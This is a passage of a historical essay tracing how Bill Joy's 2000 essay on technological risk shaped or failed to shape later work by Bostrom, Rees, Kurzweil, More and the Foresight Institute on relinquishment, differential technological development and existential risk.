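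However, Joy accounts for only one sentence of a note, one reference and one name in a list, and none of the paper's arguments depends on him. The paper also lacks the features that set Joy apart from his sources. Bostrom does not use the abbreviation GNR or the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", worry that a nanotechnological shield might develop an autoimmune disorder, or treat the abandonment of biological weapons as a model for civilian research. His policy advice, which includes speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, differs sharply from Joy's, though he does not name Joy when he gives it. He also complains that there is more scholarly work on the dung fly than on existential risks, so he apparently did not think the essay had done much to fill that gap.

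Bostrom's later remarks fit this reading. In the talk transcribed by IEET, he named Leslie, Martin Rees, the judge Richard Posner and himself as nearly the only people to have written at length on the topic in the previous decade. He then said many others had been concerned in various ways, and the first he named was "Bill Joy, of course". In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom credits Drexler with beginning to chart the strategic challenges of nanotechnology.

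The evidence clearly favors reading Bostrom's citation of Joy as a courtesy rather than a sign that the essay shaped the 2002 paper's content. Joy's effect on the paper's timing is harder to judge, because a conversation whose content is unknown could have mattered a great deal or hardly at all. Joy may have helped persuade Bostrom that the moment was right for a full treatment, or given him a more receptive audience. But while Bostrom credited the controversy with drawing attention to these issues, he had been interested in them since at least 1997.

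## Was the early policy advice an answer to Joy's call for relinquishment?

Joy could also have influenced people who rejected his advice, because his call for relinquishment gave them a clear position to argue against. Max More and Ray Kurzweil both set out their own policies in replies that named him. It is harder to tell whether Bostrom was answering Joy, because he argued in 2002 that people would get around bans but did not say whose proposed ban he had in mind.

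### Replies in the spring of 2000

Three days after the magazine went on sale, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on artificial intelligence, objected in *Questions for Kurzweil and Joy* (2000), which suggested four questions for a radio interview with the two men. He asked whether humanity could really expect never to meet an intelligence greater than its own and, if not, whether it would be better to face that danger as soon as possible and so escape other, avoidable dangers, such as nuclear and biological war. He thought history showed that nobody can commit to not developing a technology, only to not developing it first. He also suspected that government controls would slow military work less than the civilian inventions that cushion change.

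Yudkowsky called the threats Joy described "more or less real" and the remedies "unworkable" in *Re: Bill Joy again*, a mailing-list post from early 2001. Readers in these circles already knew of the threats. *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), another post, quotes the contributor M. E. Smith, who had noticed that much of Joy's essay paralleled what Drexler wrote about "engines of destruction".

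On May 7, the philosopher More published a much longer reply, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute was a transhumanist organization that had grown out of a magazine he helped found in 1988, and he was plainly annoyed that Joy had never consulted it. He accused Joy of ignoring earlier work, which was somewhat unfair, since Joy had quoted Drexler, Moravec and Kurzweil at length. More also misremembered the conversation that started Joy worrying, replacing John Searle with Moravec.

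Max More argued that relinquishment could not work, because six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that offered them medicine, wealth and weapons. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear arms, even though these are relatively easy to detect. A partial ban, he argued, would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible countries and leave the technology to everyone else. He wanted open societies to speed up development instead, and to work especially on defending against nanotechnology, disabling engineered pathogens and limiting runaway AI.

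More's other argument was moral. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the possibility of an infinite loss makes a small sacrifice seem clearly worthwhile. More replied that this sacrifice would be enormous, because the same technologies might cure diseases that were killing millions of people. He called aging and death the "serial extinction of humanity". He then claimed more than he needed to, arguing that mere survival is inadequate and that relinquishment would therefore not be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of survival. Someone who ranks survival first can set that claim aside and still accept his practical objections.

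### Kurzweil's narrower version

More credited Kurzweil with the idea of "fine-grained relinquishment", so Kurzweil must have stated it by early May. He had already made a partial concession to Joy on April 1, at the Stanford symposium described in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*. He first mocked Joy with a made-up press release in which Joy stopped all work on software and hardware because it might harm the world. Within half an hour, however, he admitted that going full speed ahead on everything was probably naive and that some caution was wise.

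*Wired* printed responses from 85 readers in its July issue. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a mailing-list post, quotes several of them and reports, with disappointment, that most were generally favorable to Joy. Kurzweil wrote in his letter that he and Joy both wanted technology to progress and differed, if at all, on the "granularity" of relinquishment. He added that giving up specific things would not solve the problem but would "give us more time to develop the necessary defensive technologies". Vernor Vinge liked the word "granularity" but warned against any relinquishment that needs "nonrelinquished enforcement", presumably because the enforcers would have to keep what everybody else gave up.

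In *Promise and Peril*, a fuller reply published that October, Kurzweil (2000) distinguished three levels of relinquishment. Kaczynski wanted people to renounce all technology. Joy, as Kurzweil read him, wanted them to abandon whole fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil himself would give up only particular dangerous designs. He thought Joy's position untenable because miniaturization leads to nanotechnology, and countless laboratories and companies are pursuing it for different reasons. A government could not close it like a single project. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground and give terrorists a monopoly on the expertise. To show how closely technology's benefits and dangers are connected, he quoted an unnamed "observer" and then revealed that it was Kaczynski, much as he had done in the book that alarmed Joy.

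He gave two examples of relinquishment he supported. One was a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. The other was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. Under the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, which could be set not to send them. Engineered viruses carry their own genes, so this safeguard is not available for them.

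Such rules bind only the people who accept them, and More had admitted that less cautious developers would refuse even fine-grained relinquishment. Kurzweil's policy therefore depends on defenses, and he cited computer viruses as evidence that defenses work. He put the damage from viruses at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. But the world can absorb thousands of successful attacks on software, and it might not survive one successful attack with a self-copying nanomachine. Kurzweil answered that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat, which is surely true, but even an intense response could fail to stop one attack.

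Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), kept Joy's abbreviation GNR and most of his reply from 2000, but named the environmental writer Bill McKibben as an advocate of relinquishment. Joy appeared mainly as a partner in an ongoing dialogue. Kurzweil also added two exceptions to the Foresight guideline, for interstellar probes and for a planetary immune system of nanobots. Robert Freitas thought that stockpiled factories producing defenders that could not replicate should be enough. Kurzweil agreed for the early stages, but expected that the defenders would eventually need to replicate. His immune-system exception therefore covered the machines that Joy feared would turn on the biosphere. Kurzweil also conceded that the broadcast architecture would not work for strong AI, because intelligence is "inherently impossible to control". His narrower relinquishment therefore had very little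 to offer on robotics, the last of Joy's three fields.

### Bostrom's argument about the order of inventions

Bostrom starts by predicting that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent people from developing it. The world has many independent governments and limited surveillance, so no ban will be fully effective if the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories.

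The danger of an imperfect ban depends on the technology. Bostrom gives the example of ozone-destroying chemicals, where an imperfect ban may be enough because a few violators do limited damage. With nanobots that replicate in the natural environment, even a single breach could destroy humanity.

Governments and researchers can still affect how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which one arrives first. Bostrom called the resulting policy "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For nanotechnology, he wanted defenses in place before many independent powers could attack. He thought a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to build than a global immune system against it, so without deliberate effort the nanobot would probably come first. In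 biology, he wanted more work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as long as possible. He considered work that helps attack and defense equally to be neutral, unless a responsible country does it and so increases its lead over potential enemies.

Bostrom also wanted superintelligence early, which was nearly the opposite of Joy's advice. He reasoned that we will have to face its dangers at some point whatever we do, whereas it could reduce other dangers. It could advise on policy, and it could speed up nanotechnology so much that the gap between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defense would be short. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology might be worth having first if it matters that superintelligence comes from copying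 human minds into computers, because nanotechnology would make the copying much easier.

Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 20 percent risk of extinction if it comes first, superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk whenever it comes, and a superintelligence that turned out well would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 5 percent. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then 64 percent if nanotechnology comes first (0.8 × 0.8) and 76 percent if superintelligence does (0.8 × 0.95).

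This argument assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If hurrying to build it raised its risk above about 33 percent, the advantage would be gone. Bostrom doesn't discuss that possibility in this passage. This omission is the weakest part of his case, since a badly programmed superintelligence is fourth on his own list of ways for humanity to go extinct.

### A reply to Joy, or older advice?

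There is a reasonable case that Bostrom was answering Joy. Relinquishment was the best-known proposal of its kind when Bostrom wrote, and he had talked with Joy. Parts of Bostrom's policy had also appeared in replies to Joy. Kurzweil's letter proposed giving up some designs to buy time for defenses, and Yudkowsky had asked Joy why we shouldn't face superintelligence first. Bostrom cites a later work by Yudkowsky elsewhere in the paper. Joy could have influenced Bostrom indirectly, through Kurzweil and Yudkowsky.

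But Drexler had already made Bostrom's argument against bans and proposed much of the same remedy. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler rejects every strategy for stopping research but says that opposition to new technology will still be useful. He recommends "selective, intelligently targeted delay", so that the threats arrive only once people are ready to meet them. He wants activists to guide the advance rather than halt it. He also expects dangerous replicators to be far simpler to design than the systems that could stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system.

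Drexler also proposed ways to gain time. The first developers could distribute assemblers (machines that build things atom by atom) that make only what their programs allow. Researchers who needed more freedom could use sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, which would incinerate their contents if anyone broke in. The developers could also destroy their records of how they built the first assemblers. Drexler called such measures "delaying tactics" because others would eventually build assemblers on their own. Bostrom mentions the sealed laboratories in his paper and credits Drexler.

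In his next section, Bostrom borrows wording from Mark Gubrud when he recommends a gradual shift from "unilateral strength" to "an integrated international security system". In a paper on nanotechnology and security, which is in the Foresight Institute's archives and which Bostrom cites, Gubrud writes that we will ultimately need "an integrated international security system" and criticizes unilateral "peace through strength". Nothing in Bostrom's policy advice follows Joy's wording so closely, and he doesn't use the word "relinquishment" there.

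Bostrom also leaves Joy's objection to shields unanswered. Joy worried that a shield might itself attack the biosphere, in which case building it first would do little good. Anyone replying to Joy would have had to address this. Bostrom asks how hard a foolproof immune system would be to design, but not whether it might be as dangerous as the replicators.

Bostrom's differential technological development is probably Drexler's strategy, extended to other fields and given a name. Bostrom's preference for early superintelligence is closer to Yudkowsky's question, although Drexler had also counted on very fast automated engineering to design the shields. Yudkowsky asked his question so soon after Joy's essay appeared that he probably already held the view. Joy may have made bans a more pressing subject for Bostrom, but Bostrom could have made his argument without Joy.

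### Temporary limits and the use of force

Just before he introduces differential technological development, Bostrom describes a case in which he thinks restricting research would be essential. In this scenario, a leading laboratory has just built a general-purpose assembler. Dangerous replicators will be much easier to make than a defense against them, and designs for them may already be on the internet. Most of the research behind the assembler is in the open literature, so other laboratories will soon have their own. Before long the technology will reach hate groups and perhaps "lone psychopaths", and one of them will eventually destroy the biosphere.

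In that situation, Bostrom writes, the only option is to stop the assembler from spreading until reliable countermeasures are in place. He would temporarily limit the uses of assemblers and monitor them thoroughly, but not necessarily ban them. He hopes that most countries would agree willingly. The coalition would first put pressure on those that refused, and if persuasion failed, it would use or threaten force.

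Bostrom thinks that preventing human extinction overrides the usual prohibition on violating another country's sovereignty. He would treat a country's decision to go ahead with a dangerous technology without adequate regulation as an act of aggression, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He thinks the intervention should be no larger than necessary, and that it may be right to compensate the country's people, since most would have had no part in the decision. He wants public debate about this in advance, because democracies would find it hard to act before the danger had been demonstrated, and the first demonstration could itself cause extinction.

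Bostrom's advice is much closer to Joy's than the phrase "differential technological development" suggests. Both men wanted international limits on a dangerous technology and inspectors to check that countries observed them. Bostrom was harsher about enforcement. He was prepared to support attacking a country that had not attacked anyone, whereas Joy relied on treaties, inspections, professional ethics and whistleblowers.

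Drexler had rejected enforcing a ban by conquest, partly because the conqueror would have to watch the whole world forever. Bostrom's version has to last only until the defenses are ready. It also resembles Drexler's prediction that the first power with assemblers would probably use its strength to keep rivals from catching up.

Bostrom's proposal has a weakness that he had identified himself. If one breach could be terminal and no ban can prevent every breach, his temporary controls could fail too. The threat of force makes a breach by a government less likely, but it does little to stop a small group working in secret.

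### Does an imperfect ban defeat relinquishment?

Some of the early criticism was aimed at a proposal Joy had not made. Max More told him that six billion people would not "read the Dalai Lama" and go along with the plan, but Joy had never expected goodwill to be enough and had asked for verification on an unprecedented scale. He and his critics agreed that relinquishment based on trust alone would fail. The 1972 convention on biological weapons, which Joy cited as a precedent, supports their view. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union violated it by running a huge secret weapons program.

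Drexler's objection about the hacker in a basement is more serious, because it applies to verification as well. Even so, an imperfect ban could be better than none. Rejecting it requires the further premise that a ban would weaken defenders more than attackers. Kurzweil, More and Yudkowsky all believed something like this. It is plausible for vaccines, where the same research serves both sides, but less so for a technology that nobody yet has, where a ban could simply delay everyone.

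How long the ban has to last also matters a great deal. If it had a 1 percent chance of failing each year (another invented figure), the chance of at least one failure would be about 10 percent over ten years and about 63 percent over a century. A government might accept a 10 percent risk while its scientists worked on a defense, but a 63 percent risk is hard to accept if a single failure means extinction.

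Joy concluded that no shield would be safe, so he needed a ban that would last indefinitely. Bostrom expected a defense to arrive eventually and needed a ban only until then. Imperfect enforcement is therefore a much bigger problem for Joy's proposal than for Bostrom's, but only because they disagreed about whether anyone could build a trustworthy defense.

### The same argument about AI

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, opposed relinquishing AI research in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He argued that governments could not verify a ban and that it would favor the countries most willing to cheat. He also expected AI to help people assess the dangers of other new technologies, much as Bostrom had. He therefore wanted governments to support work on friendly AI, which is designed to remain beneficial to people.

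The argument about verification has become weaker since then. Bostrom had limited his claim to technologies that do not need rare materials or large plants, and in 2010 AI research seemed to fit that description. The most capable AI models now depend on scarce chips and enormous data centers, which inspectors could find. A temporary limit is therefore more practical than Drexler, Bostrom or McGinnis had reason to expect, though people may eventually be able to evade a ban by using better methods to build similar systems with far less computing power.

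Calls for such limits have returned. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The statement does not mention Joy, who would probably have welcomed it, but its structure is closer to Bostrom's temporary controls because it specifies what would end the prohibition. It also reverses Bostrom's 2002 advice to get superintelligence early.

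## What does Martin Rees's 2003 book take from the essay?

Martin Rees names Joy in his book and shares Joy's fear of what individuals could soon do with new technology. But he rejects Joy's call for relinquishment, and he came to the subject mainly through nuclear arms control, which he had spoken about for years.

Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal since 1995, published the book in 2003 as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. In *Science in a Complex World*, a lecture he gave in London in June 2004, he said his own title had ended in a question mark. The British publishers removed it, and the American publishers changed "Century" to "Hour" because, he joked, Americans like instant gratification.

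### The book

In *Our final hour*, Rees (2003) begins with the pace of technical change and asks whether humanity survived the Cold War by luck. The next three chapters, "Post-2000 threats: terror and error", "Perpetrators and palliatives" and "Slowing science down?", are the closest to Joy's essay. They fill 48 of the 188 pages before the notes, according to the page numbers listed by the bookseller eCampus. Rees then covers asteroids, environmental damage, and experiments with a tiny chance of destroying the world. He ends with a short chapter on "the doomsday philosophers", followed by the limits of science and the future of life beyond Earth.

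Among the new threats, Rees worries most about biology. Turney (2003) points out in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* that engineered viruses are closer to reality than the self-copying nanomachines and superintelligent robots Rees also discusses. Rees expects trouble from both accidents and malice, or "bio-error or bio-terror", a phrase of his that Turney quotes.

Rees offers less on remedies. He wants to narrow the gap between rich and poor, presumably so that fewer people have a grievance, and he thinks people may have to tolerate a degree of surveillance that only police states used to impose. Turney found little cause for hope in this, but the surveillance does follow from the threat. Joy wanted inspectors to check laboratories and companies, which would not be enough if the danger is one person with ordinary equipment.

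On slowing science, Rees asks for caution and for more people to have a say in the decisions. In *End of the world?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the physicist Robert Park quotes Rees's call for "a circumspect attitude" toward innovations with even a small chance of a catastrophic result. Universe Today's reviewer also understood Rees to want extra precautions, but not an end to exploration.

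### What Rees made of Joy

In a short, irritable review of the book on his website, Fourmilab (2003), the programmer John Walker complained that Rees labels almost everybody he names according to whether he approves of them. The physicist Freeman Dyson is a "futurist" and Kurzweil a "guru", while Joy is the co-founder of Sun Microsystems and "the inventor of the Java computer language". Walker thought this overstated Joy's part in Java, which was mainly James Gosling's design. Rees therefore treated Joy as a credible source and, if anything, inflated his credentials, but this doesn't show which ideas he took from the essay.

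Rees said in the 2004 lecture that he was surprised one of the heroes of computing had written such an article, and in *Wired* "of all places". He recalled that *The Times* of London had likened it to the 1940 memorandum in which the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls alerted the British government to the possibility of an atomic bomb. He was less impressed by the essay's content, and Joy's fear of computers taking over still seemed to him "rather like science fiction".

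A year later, in his TED talk *Is this our final century?*, Rees (2005) called Joy's solution "absurdly naive" because any discovery has both good and dangerous consequences, and the scientist who makes it usually has no idea what the applications will be. In the earlier lecture he had used the example of the laser, whose inventors did not foresee that surgeons would use it on detached retinas. If scientists can't tell in advance which research will turn out to be dangerous, they can't give up only that research.

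In both talks, Rees mistakenly called Joy's proposal "fine-grained relinquishment". The phrase was Kurzweil's, as More's reply for the Extropy Institute shows.

The slip does little harm to Rees's argument, which works better against Joy than against Kurzweil. Kurzweil would give up particular designs, which an engineer can recognize without predicting where a whole line of research will lead. Joy would limit the pursuit of knowledge, so someone would have to decide what to restrict before its applications were known.

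But the objection shows only that relinquishment would sacrifice valuable research. Joy had conceded that dangerous and useful research overlap, and he was willing to lose some of the benefits. Rees holds that we must accept risks to enjoy what science offers, but also that even a tiny probability of catastrophe is unacceptable if the harm could be global. It's hard to see how anyone could act on both beliefs without giving up some research, which Rees did want to do. He said scientists should forgo experiments that are themselves risky or unethical. He told Vision, in *Our Fragile Future*, that he hoped people would "underplay those technologies that are most threatening", and at TED he spoke of choosing which doors to leave closed.

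Rees was therefore closer to Joy than "absurdly naive" suggests. They differed mostly about enforcement. Joy believed that strict verification could work, whereas Rees expected even rules with international support to be as hard to enforce as the drug laws. Both talks came after the book, so they are better evidence of how Rees judged Joy than of what he had learned from him.

### Fanatics and accidents

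Joy and Rees are most alike in their concern about the power of individuals. Joy feared that knowledge-enabled mass destruction would empower "extreme individuals". Rees told Vision that people who found him too pessimistic were in denial about the "greater empowerment of individuals and small groups by new technology". He said there have always been a few people who would cause mass death if they could, but until now the damage any of them could do was limited.

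Some invented numbers show why this worried him. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the people able to make a deadly pathogen would release it in a given year. If 1,000 people have the skill, the expected number of attacks is one per century. If a million people have it, the expected number is ten per year, even though people are no more malicious. The risk grows with the number of people who have the skill, and Rees thought that by 2020 there would be thousands or even millions of them.

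Rees and Joy both use the word "empowerment", but this is poor evidence of borrowing, as it was in Bostrom's case. Rees also had a better authority than Joy for the biological threat. In the 2004 lecture he quoted a warning from a US National Academy of Sciences report that a few people with specialized skills could cheaply produce a range of lethal biological weapons. He compared the likely attacker to an arsonist or to the people who write computer viruses.

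Rees also made an argument about local disasters that Joy did not. In a closely connected world, he said, news coverage would spread the effects of even a small attack, because everyone would know it could happen again anywhere, at any time. One person could then disrupt a whole society without killing many people. Such an attack is more likely than the human extinction Joy warned about, but its damage would be much less permanent.

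One feature of the book, its set of technological threats, does point toward Joy. Turney's summary runs from genetically modified organisms to self-reproducing nanomachines to superintelligent robots, and that grouping was Joy's. But by 2003 Kurzweil and others had been debating Joy's three technologies in print for three years, so Rees could have picked up the list without relying on the essay.

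### Older and newer sources

When Vision asked Rees why he had written the book, he did not mention Joy. He said he had spent many years giving talks to students and other groups on scientific responsibility, arms control and the environment, and had gathered his notes from lectures and articles into a book. Because he was not an expert in many of the relevant sciences, he tried to quote people who were. In the review *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, the former British diplomat Tickell (2003) also describes the book as originally a collection of essays, and finds some of its arguments a bit disconnected.

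Rees's model of a responsible scientist came from the arms-control movement. He was the physicist Joseph Rotblat, whom Rees knew personally. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, before the first test, and later founded the Pugwash movement, which brings scientists together to work against nuclear war. Joy told the story of Los Alamos to show that research gathers a momentum nobody controls, whereas Rees admired the many physicists who went on to campaign for arms control for the rest of their lives. He wanted biologists and computer experts to do the same. Joy's proposed oath for scientists has a similar purpose, but Rees did not need Joy for this idea.

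Rees also measured the other threats against nuclear war. It still bothered him most when South China Morning Post profiled him after the book came out, in *Doomsday prophet places a bet against the odds*. He cited estimates that the Cold War had carried a risk of about 20 percent and compared it to Russian roulette, in which the chance of death is one in six. According to University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020), he called that gamble "blazingly foolish" in the book, except for someone who places very little value on life. Surviving the gamble doesn't show that it was prudent, and he thought a new superpower standoff could bring it back later in the century.

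Rees liked to remind audiences that fears of human extinction predate the atomic bomb. He opened the 2004 lecture by citing a 1902 lecture in which H. G. Wells listed ways humanity might end, including a pestilence, something from space, and "some drug or wrecking madness in the mind of man".

The attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States that autumn came between Joy's essay and Rees's book. The September 11 attacks changed how readers received this material, and probably how Rees presented it. Joy had to ask his readers to imagine a small group bent on mass murder, but by 2003 Turney and Tickell could simply mention September 11. Turney thought the new item on the old list of dangers was the "few deranged souls" who could now change the odds.

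The last shared source is the doomsday argument, which Joy took from Leslie. Rees's chapter on "the doomsday philosophers" is the shortest in the book, at six pages. He could easily have learned of the argument without Joy, since he and Brandon Carter, who devised it, had both been doctoral students of the Cambridge cosmologist Dennis Sciama.

Much of the rest of the book has no equivalent in Joy's essay. Rees discusses the worry that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, might destroy the Earth or even the universe once it started running. Physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but Rees wanted to know who should decide whether to run an experiment with even a tiny risk of it. As a cosmologist, he also considers what would be lost if humanity went extinct. The Sun has about six billion years left, and Rees writes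 that the "post-human potential" is so immense that no one could want human actions to foreclose it. Joy feared a posthuman future, so he would be unlikely to give that as a reason for survival.

On this evidence, Rees probably would have written much the same book if Joy had never published the essay. He respected Joy but argued against the policy Joy proposed. Joy also gave him a prominent example of a technologist alarmed by technology. The essay may have made Rees take nanotechnology and robots more seriously than an arms-control campaigner otherwise would, though he remained doubtful about both.

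### Four estimates of different things

In his best-known sentence, which Tickell quotes in his review, Rees gives today's civilization at best an even chance of lasting until 2100. People often compare this with the estimates of Leslie, Kurzweil and Bostrom, but the four men were estimating different things.

| Who | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie (1996) | At least 30 percent, as Joy cites it | Human extinction | The next five centuries, a limit that Joy leaves out |
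| Kurzweil, quoted by Joy (2000) | A better than even chance of success | Humanity "making it through" | None given |
| Bostrom (2002) | Not below 25 percent | Existential disaster, which includes permanent and drastic loss of potential | None given |
| Rees (2003) | 50 percent or more | A setback to civilization as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war | Up to 2100 |

Leslie's 30 percent risk over five centuries comes to about 7 percent per century if spread evenly. Rees's figure is for a single century, but most of the disasters it covers would leave survivors. If one in twenty of those disasters led to extinction (an invented proportion), his estimate would imply about a 2.5 percent risk of extinction by 2100, and he would be more hopeful than Leslie about the survival of the species.

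Many summaries nevertheless present Rees's number as the odds of human extinction. The publishers encouraged this with the British subtitle, *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, and a blurb for the American edition that gave humanity a "mere" 50–50 chance of surviving the next century. Fifteen years later, Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future* introduced an interview with Rees by saying that he had given humanity only a marginal chance. Rees replied that it was "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out". He had told Vision the same thing when it asked about the odds of survival, and explained that his estimate referred to the survival of civilization.

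Rees is partly to blame for the confusion. Directly after the sentence about civilization, he writes that twenty-first-century technology could foreclose life's "human and posthuman future", so a reader could easily think the 50 percent applied to that claim too.

Reviewers doubted the number. Turney called it "eye-catching, but pretty much guesswork", since many of the dangers have a very small chance of a very bad result. He added that this was no comfort. Tickell also questioned the odds, because he had more faith in people's ingenuity once they recognize a problem. Neither proposed a better figure. The criticism seems fair, but it applies equally to the other three estimates, which also rest on personal judgment.

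Park put the threat from gray goo at zero because bacteria are already tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and they stop when the local food runs out. This is a good reason to doubt that gray goo would arise easily, but it doesn't justify putting the risk at zero, because Drexler had imagined replicators that could eat almost anything. Park also objected that caution harms people too. If HIV had appeared a decade earlier, he wrote, doctors could not have identified the infection until patients had full-blown AIDS, and the epidemic would have been far worse.

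### A bet on a million casualties

Rees had already used *Wired* to stake money on part of his forecast. In May 2002, two years after Joy's essay, the magazine introduced the Long Bets Foundation, which holds the stakes for public wagers on the future and gives the winnings to charity. Kurzweil, Danny Hillis and Nathan Myhrvold took part. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) listed Rees's prediction among those still waiting for an opponent. He offered $1,000 that "bioterror, or bioerror" would lead to a million casualties in a single event by 2020, though he said he hoped to lose. Turney and others reported the prediction as a million deaths, but "casualties" normally includes the injured.

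In 2017, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of Rees's bet for $400. Covid-19 easily exceeded a million casualties within six months, so the bet came to depend on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan or passed naturally from animals to people. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, recalled that he and Rees quickly agreed that a laboratory origin would make Rees the winner, and that the early consensus for an animal origin was too weak to settle the matter. In June 2021, Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, was still discussing whether it was time to name a winner.

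The following year Rees and Pinker adopted a criterion from the forecasting website Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley, who believes the virus leaked, went through the list in December 2024 and found that none had said so. By then Pinker was writing of "my winning the bet".

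Pinker won the bet under its rules, which depended on what agencies were prepared to say. But he told Ridley that he would put the probability of a leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak, so both men apparently believed that Rees had probably been right.

Even a proven leak would have supported only half of Rees's argument. It would have been a clear and terrible case of bioerror, but because the laboratory belonged to a large, well-funded research institute, it would have provided little evidence about the lone fanatic whom he and Joy both feared.

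### The Cambridge centre

In 2012 Rees helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype. Rationale's *About Martin Rees*, a short author's note, describes the centre as bringing together a scientist, a philosopher and a software entrepreneur. The centre itself calls Rees its co-founder in a notice about a newspaper interview in which he named human ingenuity as a bigger threat than asteroids. Neither text mentions Joy or suggests that the founders looked back to his essay, but both are too brief for the omission to mean much. The centre's name uses Bostrom's term, although Bostrom's definition would exclude most of the disasters that Rees thought most likely.

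## How did the first singularity and nanotechnology organizations use the essay?

The Cambridge centre opened twelve years after Joy's essay, but other organizations responded to it within weeks. The Foresight Institute had known Joy since 1989 and had drafted safety rules for nanotechnology a year before he published. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence did not yet exist in April 2000, but its main author had been arguing for years that the singularity should come soon.

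### Foresight's guidelines

Joy spoke at Foresight's first conference, in Palo Alto in October 1989. According to Foresight Institute's *1989*, a short history of the event, he asked the audience what they could do with a trillion processors and admitted that he had trouble picturing it himself. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle spoke at the same meeting about controlling self-replicating systems, so Joy had the chance to hear nanotechnologists discuss that subject more than ten years before he wrote about it.

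Foresight began drafting its safety rules at a workshop in Monterey, California, on February 19–21, 1999, attended by Drexler, Merkle and at least ten others. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), the agenda for a later meeting, records the next steps. Merkle attached early drafts to testimony he gave Congress in June 1999. Neil Jacobstein, who chaired Foresight's sister organization, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, led discussions of the text that May and November and described it at a Stanford colloquium in January 2000. In the transcript of that talk, *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, Jacobstein promised to discuss some risks "that are not usually talked about in the research community". The drafters were still debating whether the rules were ready for wide publication when Joy's essay came out.

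These dates rule out the essay as the origin of the guidelines, but Joy contributed a little to the final text. Foresight invited him to its May 2000 gathering on the theme "Confronting Singularity". Grigg's mailing-list post, *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute* (2000), reproduced an announcement that used Joy's name to attract people. The organizers planned to ask whether to "embrace" new technologies or "relinquish" some of them, and they provisionally gave Joy a session on whether anyone debugging a human-level AI should take the Hippocratic oath. He also joined Jacobstein's discussion of the draft guidelines. The Foresight Institute credits him with several constructive suggestions, including one that developers should have to carry insurance.

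That suggestion could have been a mild reform or a ban, depending on the details. Joy's essay had cited David Forrest's argument that no developer could pay for destroying the biosphere. No insurer could either, so requiring developers to insure against that loss would stop the work. The published guidelines propose a milder measure, possible insurance discounts for developers who certify compliance, but they also list insurance requirements as a possible way to enforce later versions.

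Most of the other rules concern engineering. Replicators should depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, or on broadcast instructions. They should have termination dates and leave audit trails. If a machine carries its own blueprint, the designer should encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the whole plan and the machine can't evolve. The drafters modeled their rules on those that the US National Institutes of Health had issued for genetic engineering almost 25 years earlier, which let research continue under supervision. Joy's model was the US government's shutdown of its biological weapons program.

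The drafters declined to endorse any treaty. They argued that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who evaded it. Bostrom made much the same point in 2002, when he doubted that anyone could make a ban "100% watertight", so the guidelines, like Drexler, are a possible source for his argument.

Foresight released the guidelines on June 14, 2000, three months after Joy's essay went on sale. Its press release, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), does not mention Joy and traces the work to Drexler's thinking in the late 1970s. The essay may have settled the debate about whether to publish, since the May agenda credited the essay with raising public awareness of self-replicating technologies. But the Monterey group had planned from the start to put the text on the web after a year of discussion, so Joy probably changed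 the release date by a few months at most.

Joy helped with the guidelines without necessarily coming to trust their authors. According to a notice on the Foresight Institute's site, an article on nanotechnology in the next day's issue of *Nature* ended with Joy calling Drexler "naive" about the technology's dangers.

The May agenda also lists Bostrom as an organizer of a session on robotics, so he and Joy were both on the program eleven months before Bostrom gave his own talk on extinction. Bostrom does not appear in Foresight's list of photographs from the event, so he may not have gone. If he did, that weekend is a likely occasion for at least one of the discussions with Joy that he acknowledged in 2002.

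### The Stanford panel

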